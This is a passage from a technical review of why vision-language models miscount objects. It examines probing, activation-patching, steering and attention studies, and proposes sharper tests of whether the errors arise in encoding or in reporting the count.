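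It did so almost always for one to three stones and slightly less often for four. For five stones, the figure is 77.2% in the paper's text and 73.25% in a caption, so its summary that the answer drops to exactly $N-k$ is a little too strong. Pang and colleagues attribute the errors to a shift in attention when many tokens are missing.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that the model measures the share of the board's 361 points that hold a black stone. Masking $k$ of $N$ stones leaves $N-k$ stones among $361-k$ points, and the model would read this share as

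$$\hat N = 361 \times \frac{N-k}{361-k}.$$

With up to three masked stones, this always rounds to $N-k$. With four, it rounds one too high only on boards with 49 stones, and with five, on every board with 41 or more. If all counts are equally common, the predicted accuracies are 100%, 98% and 80%, close to the reported pattern. Every error should then be one too high and come from one of the fullest boards, which Pang and colleagues could check.

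The experiment is also evidence against the model relying on a total stored in some other encoder token, because masking a few stones would then not lower the answer so exactly. The Go model's later layers seem to compute the count from marks for individual stones. This differs from the background signal in Qwen2.5-VL, but the Go model has only two language layers.

Masking removes everything in a token, so it doesn't show that the model uses the same feature as the probe. Changing activations only along the probe's direction, as other studies do, would test this more directly. Pang and colleagues also don't report masking white stones or empty points, a natural control that should leave the answer unchanged. They did not mask tokens in Qwen3-VL-32B or on boards with 50 or more stones, where the small model fails. The test therefore shows how the small model counts when it succeeds, but not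 whether it still uses the marks when it miscounts.

### Patched states that the model never produces

All these interventions create combinations of activations that don't arise when the model processes an image without intervention. If the model reacts unusually to such a state, the result may be weak evidence of how it normally counts. The interventions differ in how artificial the states are and in what a changed answer can establish.

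| Intervention | What is unnatural about it | What a changed answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Setting tokens to zero | The model never produces zero vectors | The model needs something in those tokens |
| Swapping all image tokens | In later layers, the text tokens have already read the other image | Later layers still read count-related information from the image tokens |
| Swapping one object's token | The token disagrees with the rest of the image | The token affects the answer through more than its own object |
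| Copying into a placeholder | The vectors come from another input | Later layers can read a number from them |
| Masking an object's token | Part of the image is missing | The answer depends on that token |

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting the input cause abnormal behaviour, and suggests this may make the conclusions unreliable. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that several common interventions push activations outside their natural range. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but harmful if the patch activates a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs never trigger and that happens to produce the expected answer. Such a pathway would undermine the claim that Qwen2.5-VL normally counts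 with a running tally, but not the weaker claim that a patch can change its answer.

Checking that patched activations look normal is not enough to rule out false successes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models so that they would know which patches succeeded through those pathways. The pathways were inactive on all the ordinary test prompts. Liu and Chen then tried to identify these false successes by their distance from the nearest natural activation. On a pronoun task, this did worse than chance in every model, because the false successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones did.

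Such pathways seem to be rare for simple patches, though the evidence comes from language tasks. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual neurons leaving their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, from the same family as the language model inside Qwen2.5-VL-7B. About 30% of successful interventions on a grammar task were suspect in this model, but only for a method that searches for an effective direction while avoiding the one the model is known to use. The counting studies mostly copy whole vectors from real inputs without this search, so their risk is probably lower.

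Liu and Chen test a patch by rerunning the patched model while keeping each later neuron within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same answer, then checking how much of the patch's effect remains. This worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was unusual. Researchers could apply the test to counting by patching five-dot activations into the model's run on a three-dot image and limiting the later neurons to their ranges on ordinary five-dot images. If the model no longer answered 5, the original patch probably worked through a route that the model doesn't use to count.

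## Miscounting as a failure to report an encoded count

Probes can often recover the right number of objects from a model that states the wrong one. Several research groups conclude that these models have the count and fail only when they have to express it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The model's activations encode the true count.
2. The count survives to the late language layers.
3. The model states a different count.
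4. The fault therefore lies in turning the count into a number word.

The argument works only if the first three points hold for the same image. A probe's success on images that the model counts correctly can't explain the model's errors on other images. The encoded count must also be a total. If the activations only mark each object separately (the assumption behind the summed hidden number), the model may add up the marks incorrectly, before it has a total to report.

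### Training on images up to 49 and text up to 99

Pang and colleagues designed their Go-board experiment to rule out missing numerals as the cause of the failure. They first trained their small model's language layers to count up to 99 copies of a letter in strings of 361 characters. They then trained the whole model to count up to 49 black stones on a board, while continuing to train it on the strings. In this second phase, they set the language layers' learning rate to a hundredth of the vision encoder's to preserve the earlier training.

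The model was 100% accurate up to 99 on strings and up to 49 on boards, the largest numbers it had trained on in each format. Its accuracy on boards was 0% from 50 to 99. Its accuracy on strings also collapsed at 100, so it had not learned a general rule for counting in text either.

Pang and colleagues argue that an uncertain model would scatter its answers around the true count, so the clusters of wrong answers at 49 and at 5 and 6 suggest that the model defaulted to memorised numbers.

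The 5s and 6s may have a simpler explanation. The model writes numbers one digit at a time, and no training board had between 50 and 99 black stones. In training on boards, an answer that began with 5 was therefore always just 5, and the model learned to stop there. Given 57 stones, it might write the correct first digit and then stop. If so, the 5s should come mostly from boards with 50 to 59 stones and the 6s from boards with 60 to 69. The model would then be much closer to the right answer than its 0% accuracy suggests.

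In a second task, the model had to say whether a board had as many stones as a string had letters, answering only "True" or "False". It again trained on boards with up to 49 stones. On boards with 50 to 99 stones, its accuracy stayed above 70% (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy declined from the middle of that range and reached chance above 99 stones, although the paper's introduction gives 110 stones as an example of a successful comparison.

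This is the experiment's best evidence that the model represents a total, since marks for individual stones are not enough to compare two quantities, but the total may be rough. A model that reliably got 40% of the pairs right and guessed on the rest would score 70%, and a rough estimate is enough to reject a pair with very different numbers. The board and the string also have 361 positions each, so the model could compare the share of positions filled instead of the totals.

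### The fractured magnitude hypothesis

To explain these results, Pang and colleagues propose the "fractured magnitude hypothesis", according to which the model represents quantity separately for images and for text, with no common number space. If so, the model can't connect 75 stones with the numeral 75 unless the two appeared together in its training data.

The evidence comes from removing attention heads one by one to find the smallest set that the model needed for its answer on each task. In 73.58% of 6,400 cases, the sets for counting stones and counting letters had no head in common.

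However, the model's language module has only two layers with two heads each. If each task needed one head picked at random from the four, the two tasks would use different heads 75% of the time. If each needed two random heads, the tasks would share no heads only 17% of the time. Without knowing how many heads each task needs, we therefore can't tell from the reported figure whether the separation exceeds chance.

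The comparison task also provides evidence against a strong form of the hypothesis. If the model had two unconnected number spaces, it should have performed at chance when comparing 75 stones with 75 letters, a pairing it had never seen. It did better than chance, which implies some shared scale, even if the model can't use that scale to produce a numeral.

Pang and colleagues conclude that more data won't solve the problem and that models need an architecture or training method that enforces a common number space. Their experiment can't support the claim about data, because they withheld every board with more than 49 black stones and so tested what happens when data are missing.

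### Behaviour of larger models

The same researchers gave Qwen3-VL-32B boards of 36 points and strings of 36 characters. On strings, its accuracy was perfect for small numbers and stayed above 50% for larger ones. On boards, its accuracy fell after five stones, was close to guessing above eight and approached zero by 15. They tested no other pretrained model because the other open-weight models they considered were inaccurate even below ten.

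Qwen3-VL-32B has probably seen many captioned images of 9 to 20 objects, so missing pairings explain its failure less well than the small model's. Its errors also look different. It was often off by exactly one on strings, but on boards its answers varied widely and their average drifted away from the true count.

Pang and colleagues interpret the cloud as ungrounded guessing and treat it as further support for their hypothesis. For the small model, though, they had expected uncertainty to produce scattered errors and a broken link to the numerals to produce clustered ones. By that standard, the cloud suggests that Qwen3-VL-32B was uncertain about the quantity itself. The prompt also required row-by-row counts before the final answer, so the model may have made its mistakes while assigning stones to rows.

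Numbered tags also test whether naming the number is the problem. Once a model has tagged every disc in order, it only has to read the highest tag. Yet most of the models Jia and colleagues tested did no better with tags. The marks showed that models pointed imprecisely and lost track of discs, and both errors arise before there is a final count to report.

### Counts that fade before the output

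A count that can be decoded from a model's middle layers may not reach its last layers. In *NumerosityVLM*, the count signal in the weaker models deteriorates towards the output, so little of it may be left in their late layers when they answer. The paper describes its probing evidence as only correlational.

Zhou and colleagues traced this stage more closely with their pairs of normal and altered pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and one with three. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the normal picture and, one layer at a time, replaced the last prompt token's vector with the one from the altered picture. They measured how far each replacement moved the model's preference from the familiar count towards the altered one, using the difference between the two numerals' scores.

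The shift was small through the middle layers, then jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 in layer 27 (the model's layers are numbered 0 to 35), almost entirely because of that layer's attention step. At the last layer it reached 0.301. Replacing the vector there has the same effect on the answer as showing the altered picture, so 0.301 is the full average effect of the extra leg, an increase of only about 35% in the odds of the altered count relative to the familiar one.

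By that point, the probes also tend to predict the familiar count. So for these pictures, the model's answer largely matches the count its late layers encode, and the error arises before the output layer.

### Retraining only the output layer

Alghisi and colleagues attribute miscounting to the output layer, because their probes recovered the count almost perfectly from that layer's input vector. To test this, they trained only the output layer, using 4,860 images of white shapes and coloured plus signs. The test images showed the original 24 combinations of shape and colour, in different positions from those used in training. In a separate experiment, they trained the output layer on 3,000 photographs from PixMo-Count, balanced by count, and tested it on 480 others.

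| Model | Shapes, before | Shapes, after | Share of errors removed | Gain on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 | 52.3% | 73.5% | 44% | 3.4 points |
| LLaVA-Interleave | 45.7% | 66.6% | 39% | 4.7 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 67.5% | 81.1% | 42% | 3.6 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | 74.9% | 89.3% | 57% | 7.6 points |
| Qwen2-VL | 64.7% | 80.1% | 44% | 3.0 points |

The average gain on shapes was 17.1 points, and the largest was 21.2. The improvement carried over to new shapes and positions, so the output layer did not simply memorise its training images. On photographs, the average gain was 4.5 points, or about 21 of the 480 test images.

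Training may have produced these gains by repairing a faulty link between an existing count and its numeral, or by teaching the output layer to count from whatever information was available. The output layer is linear, so training it on labelled counts is much like training another linear probe. A linear probe on the average of the encoder's tokens also recovers the count in most of these models, so a new output layer attached directly to the encoder might count well without having repaired any link.

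If the original output layer were the only problem, retraining it should have brought accuracy close to that of the probes, but accuracy reached only 78% on average. The probes had an advantage, though, because they were trained on the same shapes as the test images, and often on the same layouts. An output layer that learned to measure area would also transfer imperfectly between shapes, because a star and a plus sign of the same width cover different areas.

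Some errors clearly had another cause. After training, the models still did unusually well on images of nine objects, and Alghisi and colleagues conclude that such biases lie deeper in the model.

Training other components can also improve counting. Che and colleagues, who reject the output-layer diagnosis, trained small sets of added weights in the attention layers using only images of dots and polygons, and sharpened the attention of selected heads. Accuracy on PixMo-Count photographs rose from 58.8% to 64.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 58.8% to 67.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Most gains from retraining the output layer on photographs were no larger, although the models and test sets differ.

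Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the language layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on altered pictures, then moved groups of the fine-tuned layers into the original model. Accuracy rose most, from 11.6% to as much as 65.2%, when they replaced the last 14 to 20 layers, and rose less when they replaced only the last three to five. Evidently, a component can learn to correct an error that another component caused.

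A more limited form of training could help distinguish fixing how a model reports a count it already encodes from teaching it to count. Researchers could freeze the output layer and add one adjustable constant to the score of each of the nine numerals. Adjusting these constants can correct a preference for certain numbers but can't teach the model to count.

Such preferences exist, at least for video. When Khoshnoodi and Bargal compared only the scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL-8B settled on "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2-8B, another vision-language model, on "eighteen". How often the models produced each number correlated at 0.41 with how common the word is in text, so word frequency accounts for about 17% of the variance. If the constants produced most of the gain from retraining, the case for a reporting failure would be much stronger.

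### Misaligned directions and steering

El-Shangiti and colleagues asked whether the true count and the model's answer depend on the same directions in the activations. They took the weights of a ground-truth probe and an output probe and extracted the main directions that each one reads. If the columns of $U_{\text{gt}}$ and $U_{\text{out}}$ hold these directions, the alignment between the probes is

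$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i,$$

where $k$ is the number of directions and the $\rho_i$ are the singular values of $U_{\text{gt}}^\top U_{\text{out}}$. A score of 1 means that the two probes read the same set of directions, and 0 means that the sets are perpendicular.

The nonlinear and circular probes scored close to 0. The linear probes scored higher but were still far from fully aligned. Low scores also occurred when the two probes read nearby layers, so a difference in depth can't explain them all. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the count in a form only weakly connected to its answer.

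Low alignment could also come from the way the probes learn. In a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, and the same count may be readable from many different directions. Two ground-truth probes trained from different random starting weights might therefore also score low. The comparison needs their alignment as a baseline, especially for Qwen3-VL-8B, which is right on up to 92% of the images in a set, so the two probes being compared have nearly the same labels.

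The researchers then tested whether changing the activations along the probe's directions changes the answer. They used InternVL2-1B and altered the vector $x$ at the last prompt token. If the model had answered $\hat{y}$ and the true count was $y$, they pushed the vector towards $y$ and away from $\hat{y}$:

$$d = \frac{w_y - w_{\hat{y}}}{\lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}}\rVert}, \qquad \tilde{x} = x + \alpha\,\frac{\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt{D}}\,d.$$

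Here $w_y$ and $w_{\hat{y}}$ are the ground-truth probe's weights for the two counts, $D$ is the number of dimensions and $\alpha$ sets the strength. InternVL2-1B's vectors have 896 dimensions, so strengths of 5 to 65 produce large changes, between 17% and 217% of the vector's own length.

On images with several colours and shapes, this steering raised accuracy from about 27% to nearly 46%. On the two sets with a single shape per image, accuracy rose by about 6 to 8 points. Steering in random directions had little effect at low strengths and lowered accuracy at high ones.

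The steering formula includes the true answer, which the researchers supplied. Steering towards "7" might make the model answer "7" even if it hadn't encoded seven objects. The experiment therefore shows that steering along the probe's directions can change the output, but it can't show that the model had encoded the right count. Steering towards a deliberately wrong count would measure how much of the effect occurs regardless of what the model encoded. Steering towards the count that the probe predicts, without using the true answer, would test whether the model's own information is enough to correct its output. Even with the right answer supplied, steering fixed only about a quarter of the errors on the set where it worked best.

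The random control isn't quite fair either. When the model is already right, $w_y$ and $w_{\hat{y}}$ are identical and the formula gives no direction, so steering should leave correct answers unchanged, while random steering can make them wrong. Yet strong steering lowered accuracy below the starting level on one set, which can't happen if the published formula leaves correct answers unchanged.

### Error detection and re-prompting

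El-Shangiti and colleagues also trained detectors to predict from the last prompt token whether the model's answer was wrong. Some detectors flag an error when a ground-truth probe and an output probe disagree. The detectors were nearly perfect for the InternVL2 models and less accurate for Qwen3-VL.

These detectors, like the ones on the vision encoder, may respond only to crowding. If a model were always right up to four objects and always wrong above that, a measure of crowding alone would predict its errors perfectly. A better test would be whether the detectors can separate right from wrong answers among images with the same number of objects.

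When a detector flagged an answer, the researchers showed the image again, repeated the answer and told the model, "That's definitely wrong. The correct count should be:". The table gives the average change in accuracy across the four synthetic sets. The middle columns give the same change when they re-prompted an equal number of random images, or every image. The last column gives the share of correctly flagged errors that the model then fixed, across sets and detectors.

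| Model | Flagged images | Random images | All images | Flagged errors fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-1B | +7.3 points | +0.1 | +0.6 | 8–17% |
| InternVL2-4B | +8.2 points | +5.4 | +7.5 | 9–28% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +1.1 points | +0.3 | +0.7 | 4–15% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +4.8 points | +1.6 | +4.8 | 25–61% |

The largest gain on any set was 15.6 points, for InternVL2-4B on mixed colours and shapes. Re-prompting every image in that set raised accuracy by 16.2 points, so the detector did not produce that gain. Detection helped most with InternVL2-1B, which often changed correct answers when the researchers re-prompted every image. For this model, detectors also worked better than using the uncertainty of its output to decide when to re-prompt.

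The new prompt rules out the model's first answer, so choosing at random among the other eight counts would fix 12.5% of errors. InternVL2-1B and Qwen3-VL-2B fixed about that share or less, so their gains are little evidence that they had encoded the right count but failed to report it.

Qwen3-VL-8B did much better. It also kept 83% to 100% of the correct answers that the detectors had wrongly flagged, even though it was told they were definitely wrong. This suggests that it has some information about which answers are right, although there were few such false alarms. Many of its errors may also be near misses, in which case moving to a neighbouring number would often correct them.

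### Probe accuracy on miscounted images

To support the reporting explanation, a probe has to recover the true count on the images that the model gets wrong, and do so more often than a suitable baseline. Most studies report only accuracy over all images. If the probe is right on a share $p$ of them and the model on a share $m$, the probe must be right on at least

$$\frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

of the miscounted images. For LLaVA-OneVision, which counted 67.5% of the CIVET images correctly, a probe with 98% overall accuracy would have to be right on at least 94% of the errors. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which counted 90.6% of the single-colour, single-shape images correctly, a probe with 95% overall accuracy might be right on as few as 47% of the errors.

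The baseline for a probe should take the model's answer into account. On SynDot, about 84% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers are off by exactly one. Changing each wrong answer by one, up or down at random, would correct about 42% of them. A probe that recovered 40% of the true counts on these images would therefore do no better than this random correction, although it would far exceed the 10% expected from choosing at random among ten counts.

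Zhou and colleagues come closest to this test for still images. They trained their probes only on photographs that the model had counted correctly, so the probes could not learn to correct the model's typical mistakes. When the model gave the familiar count for an altered picture, the probes still decoded the true count at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B model.

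These shares are substantial, but they have no baseline. A natural baseline would be how often the same search finds the altered count in the unaltered picture. If the probes sometimes found three legs on an ordinary ostrich, that rate would have to be subtracted from the result.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal test this indirectly for repeated actions in video. On synthetic clips with 7 to 20 repetitions, neither Qwen3-VL-8B nor Cosmos-Reason2-8B ever came within one of the true count. Both models therefore miscounted every clip, yet linear probes came within one on about 90% to 94% of them. Always guessing the same number would come within one on at most 21%.

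However, these clips all last four seconds, so the number of repetitions is exactly proportional to their speed, and a probe could recover the count from speed alone. The models also receive only 16 frames per clip, which can show at most eight full cycles of a flashing disc. A disc that flashes 17 times can look as if it flashed once. Above eight repetitions, the probes may be recognising frame patterns typical of each count, and the models can hardly report repetitions missing from their input.

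Real exercise videos avoid some of these problems, especially for Cosmos-Reason2-8B, which receives a median of 57 frames per clip. For clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the model's answers were within one of the true count 19.4% of the time, and the probe's predictions were within one 45.6% of the time. The probe was therefore within one on at least 32% of the clips where the model was not. Shuffling the training labels reduced the probe's performance to chance, and clip duration alone predicted the count much worse than the probe did. But a probe that detected only that a clip had many repetitions, and always predicted 17, would be within one on 43% of these clips.

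## Miscounting as a limit on the encoded count

A model can mark every object in its image tokens and still lack a precise total. Alternatively, the image tokens may hold good evidence that has too little influence on the answer. Probes could detect every object in either case. Both problems arise before the model chooses a number word, so a better output layer could only partly compensate.

### Coarse coding

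Che and colleagues argue that models encode small counts distinctly and larger ones only approximately. They plotted activations for SynDot images with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors in two dimensions so that similar ones tend to stay close together. Images of one to four dots formed separate clusters, while the clusters for larger counts increasingly overlapped.

The plot is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances, and clusters that overlap in the plot may be easy to separate in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's activations. The linear probes that Alghisi and colleagues trained on other models separated all counts from one to nine almost perfectly. The image set also makes neat clusters more likely for small counts, because SynDot has only 144 possible images of one dot and 10,296 of two dots, but hundreds of trillions of ten dots.

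Closely spaced activations don't rule out exact counting either. Hasani and colleagues found that, in lists of words, the activations for later positions lie closer together than those for earlier ones. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model whose activations they plotted, still correctly counted about 92% of lists of up to nine identical words.

The pattern of errors is better evidence for coarse coding. Suppose that a model's internal estimate follows Weber's law and that it answers with the nearest whole number. Its chance of being exactly right on $n$ dots is then

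$$P(\text{exact}) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.5}{w\,n}\right) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $w$ is the Weber fraction. A value of 0.085 reproduces Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on one to ten dots. The other predictions in the table follow from that one number.

| Dots | Exact, observed | Exact, predicted | Within one, observed | Within one, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
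| 1–10 | 73% | 73% (fitted) | 95% | 98% |
| 11–20 | 35% | 31% | 80% | 75% |
| 21–30 | 10% | 18% | 32% | 52% |

The fit is fairly good for up to 20 dots. Above 20 dots, the model does worse than the formula predicts, perhaps because it also tends to undercount.

The yes-or-no questions support the same conclusion, since the model accepted several neighbouring counts for difficult scenes. A yes-or-no answer requires no numeral, so a fault confined to producing numerals would not explain the range of accepted counts, though a general tendency to agree with the question might. For dense crowds, Che and colleagues replaced the number with phrases such as "tens of", and the model could tell tens of pigeons from millions.

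All this evidence comes from model answers, so the fault could still lie in reporting. Noise that enters when the model converts an exact total into a number word could produce the same table. In CountScope's results on images of 10 × 10 patches, the background patches gave the correct count an average probability of 0.72 for two objects and 0.49 for five. These results don't settle the matter, because CountScope also relies on the model's later layers to produce a number.

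Comparing the probe's errors with the model's on each image would help show whether the encoded total is coarse or exact. If it is coarse, a probe at the last prompt token should confuse 8 with 9 more often than 3 with 4, and when the model answers 9 for an image of 8 objects, the probe should tend to read 9 too. If the total is exact, the probe should be right on most of the images the model miscounts. The usual controls for area and repeated layouts would apply.

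### Larger counts in later layers

Hasani and colleagues suggest that the depth of the network limits how far a model can count. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an image of nine objects and copied activations into CountScope's placeholder only up to a chosen layer, leaving the model to compute the remaining layers. As they moved this cut-off from about layer 5 to about layer 16, the numbers 1 to 9 became readable one after another. The language model showed the same progression on lists of words.

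A running tally would explain why. In each layer, a token can draw only on what earlier tokens held after the previous layer. If each object's tally is the previous object's plus one, the chain needs at least one layer per step. Eight steps in about eleven layers is roughly 1.4 layers per object. At that rate, the tally would reach about 17 by the last of the 28 layers. But the count moves to the last prompt token in layers 15 to 22, so a total reached after layer 22 would come too late. This would lower the practical limit to about 13.

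This could help explain failures on 10 to 20 objects, but not the many errors on smaller sets. The same model counted correctly in fewer than half of the images of one to nine identical shapes, although all nine numbers emerge with twelve layers remaining. Extra depth doesn't seem to help much. Jia and colleagues found almost the same exact-counting range for Qwen3-VL-32B, which has 64 language layers, and Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36.

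Attention can average over all the image tokens in one step, so counting doesn't require a chain of sequential steps either. The small Go model, with only two language layers, counted up to 49 stones without error. A pretrained model may have learned to count in sequence, in which case depth would limit it, but the architecture doesn't force it to count that way.

### Partitioned images

If long counts cause the errors, splitting them into shorter ones should help. Hasani and colleagues drew lines dividing images of 10 to 20 objects into four regions, then asked the model for the total without written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 10.0% to 50.4%. With written reasoning but undivided images, accuracy reached only 15.3%.

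They also applied CountScope to each region. In the last three regions, the probability of the correct count averaged 0.37 with lines and 0.18 without. They conclude that the model restarts its tally in each region. This agrees with their results on mixed lists, where the model kept a separate tally for each kind of fruit. The apple tally restarted from one when apples reappeared after a run of oranges, but continued after a single orange.

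The weak result for written reasoning is hard to explain by depth alone. Every word the model writes passes through all the layers again, so writing down subtotals should make up for having too few layers at least as well as drawing lines does. Lines may help in another way, by making clear which objects belong to which group.

*Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, added visual structure to images and used a prompt designed for counting. On flat images of 10 to 20 target objects, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 38.8% for GPT-4o and from 5.8% to 40.8% for Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 8.5% to 10.7% for Claude Sonnet. On three-dimensional scenes, accuracy rose by 5 to 22 percentage points.

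Splitting an image into tiles can make counting less accurate. Jia and colleagues sent models four overlapping tiles, one at a time, asked for the coordinates of every object, and merged the lists. On dot arrays, this raised the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36% to 54% but lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's from 52% to 2% and Qwen3-VL-32B's from 48% to 10%. Both Qwen models often place points where there is no object, so their drop in accuracy may reflect poor pointing more than poor counting.

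The experiment with lines is hard to explain by a fault in the output layer alone. The model answers correctly five times as often with lines as without, even though the output layer and the correct answers are the same. Supporters of the reporting explanation could say that the model had already encoded the total and that the lines only put it into a form the output layer can use.

A probe for the total could test this reply. Researchers would train it on a mix of images with and without lines, then compare its accuracy on new images of each kind. Equal accuracy would mean that the lines made an existing total easier to report. If the probe, like the model's answers, were more accurate on images with lines, the lines would have improved the total itself. Lines that leave all the objects in one region would be a useful control, because they change the image without shortening the tally.

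### Feature binding

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, attributed such failures to the binding problem, the difficulty of keeping track of which features belong to which object. A model that binds features poorly might report a red square when shown a red circle and a blue square.

That mistake wouldn't change the total, since there are still two objects. To explain miscounting, the theory needs the further assumption that objects with similar features interfere with one another, causing the model to merge some of them or count some twice. It then predicts that models will count varied objects better than identical ones.

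Hasani and colleagues' accuracy figures provide a test. The table shows them for questions about the total number of objects in images of up to nine shapes.

| Objects in each image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 41.7% | 91.7% |
| Several kinds, some repeated | 62.3% | 81.1% |
| All different | 76.2% | 93.9% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved as the objects in an image became more varied, as predicted. It can't have done so merely by counting kinds of object, because it also improved on images with repeated kinds, where counting kinds gives too low a number. InternVL3.5 showed no clear trend without a system prompt describing the task in advance, but with one, its accuracy was 55.6% for identical objects and 96.2% for all-different ones. The figures for identical objects may come from only 36 images, which would make them uncertain by about 16 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

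Other results contradict the prediction that objects are easier to count when they differ. Two of the three models that Che and colleagues tested did worse on varied polygons than on identical dots, even though the polygons were larger. In El-Shangiti and colleagues' images, mixing shapes lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy, and varying colours helped only when the shapes varied too. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* also reports larger errors for multicoloured objects than for plain ones. The prediction holds for only some models and features, so similarity between objects can't be a general explanation of miscounting.

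Clutter has a more consistent effect. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) notes that models are worse at matching features to objects when the objects are crowded together or look alike. Le and colleagues tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 11 billion parameters on 3 to 12 plain shapes. Average accuracy was 39% for small shapes centred in the encoder's patches and 53% for circles 2.5 patches wide. Accuracy fell to between 11% and 28% in 14 arrangements where the shapes touched or almost touched.

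Qwen2.5-VL also counted larger objects more accurately in Hasani and colleagues' images. With well-spaced objects in images 560 pixels wide, its accuracy rose from 33% to 66% when the objects grew from 14 to 28 pixels, the width of one image token.

These effects are evidence against the idea that the error arises only in choosing the number word, because the correct word for seven circles doesn't depend on whether they touch. The reporting explanation is more plausible for well-separated objects such as Pang and colleagues' Go stones, though giving each stone its own token removes much of the difficulty of picking out individual objects.

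Researchers could test binding directly by training a detector on the image tokens and comparing its performance on identical and varied objects in the same positions. If binding failures cause the miscounts, the detector should merge or miss more of the identical objects, especially in images that the model miscounts. If it detects both kinds equally well, that would mean the model loses the count at a later stage. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* offers measures that could make this test more precise, because they separate information about which features are present from information about how those features are combined.

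### Attention to the image

Le and colleagues measured the "modality attention share", the proportion of attention in the language layers that goes to image tokens. It averaged about 10.7%, with the rest going to text. Asking the model to look at the image did not reliably change this. They conclude that models underuse visual evidence and that expectations from text determine their answers.

A low share of attention doesn't imply little influence. One attention head can carry the count while hundreds of others attend to text, and the most important head in Che and colleagues' ranking barely attends to the image. Le and colleagues found that attention often overlaps poorly with the objects when the model answers correctly. They interpret this as guessing, but background tokens can also hold count information.

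*Can Vision-Language Models Count?* provides a more direct test by changing the attention without retraining, using images with textured backgrounds and photographs from FSC-147. Some changes affected all image tokens. Others doubled the attention to object tokens, identified with a segmentation tool, and halved the attention to the background. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B.

| Change to attention | Synthetic, accuracy | Synthetic, relative error | Photographs, accuracy |
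|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0.08 | 22.0% |
| Image tokens doubled, all layers | 7% | 0.25 | 23.4% |
| Image tokens halved, all layers | 10% | 0.16 | 12.0% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, early layers | 36% | 0.08 | 20.0% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, middle layers | 10% | 0.30 | 12.0% |
| Objects doubled, background halved, late layers | 35% | 0.07 | 26.0% |

Doubling attention to the image sharply reduced accuracy on the synthetic images, with Kimi-VL-A3B's falling from 32% to 16%. This suggests that miscounting isn't simply a result of too little attention to the image. Giving the model the objects' locations raised accuracy on these images by at most three points. The photograph scores seem to come from about 50 images, so the rise from 22% to 26% amounts to two photographs.

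The collapse may mean only that the change was too crude, since later layers had never received activations of this kind. But the study also found that attention patterns were much the same for fewer than 10 objects and for more than 30, while errors were far larger in the second group, so the distribution of attention doesn't explain why errors grow with the number of objects.

Training avoids some of the crudeness, because the rest of the model can adapt. Le and colleagues fine-tuned three models on FSC-147 photographs, with and without a penalty of

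$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAS}} = \max(0,\; 0.4 - \text{MAS}),$$

which applies whenever less than 40% of attention goes to the image while the model writes its answer.

| Model | Circles, original | Circles, fine-tuned | Circles, with penalty | Photographs, fine-tuned | Photographs, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis 2.5 | 53.8% | 84.9% | 85.2% | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-VL | 48.1% | 18.2% | 30.4% | 14.0% | 13.4% |
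| InternVL3.5 | 44.6% | 63.1% | 53.7% | 14.4% | 14.9% |

The penalty made almost no difference on photographs. It gave Qwen3-VL a large gain on circles, but this recovered only part of what the model had lost in ordinary fine-tuning, and InternVL3.5 dropped nine points. Le and colleagues conclude that more attention is not enough and that models also need to attend to the right places.

Weak use could still occur without a shortage of attention if the last prompt token receives only a less precise version of the information in the image tokens. Identical probes at both positions, scored only on images the model miscounts, could detect this. If the cause is weak use, the probes should recover the count well from the image tokens but poorly from the last prompt token, whereas if it is a reporting failure, they should recover it well from both.

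### Prior knowledge and avoided numbers

Models can also rely on what they already know instead of what the image shows, as with Zhou and colleagues' three-legged ostrich. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* reports that the models that relied on memory in *Vision Language Models are Biased* included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two of the leading models of 2025.

Both camps can cite these cases as support, since the true count can often be decoded from the middle of the model but is replaced by the familiar one before the output layer. Cropping the picture to the legs would show how clear the visual evidence was. If the model counts three legs in the crop but two on the whole bird, its knowledge about ostriches has overridden a count it can make.

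Plain shapes have no familiar number, but models may still be biased toward some numerals. Qwen2.5-VL-7B counted none of Le and colleagues' 11-shape images correctly, but it was right on 20.1% of those with 12 shapes. LLaVA-1.5-7B was never right on images with 7, 8, 9 or 11 shapes.

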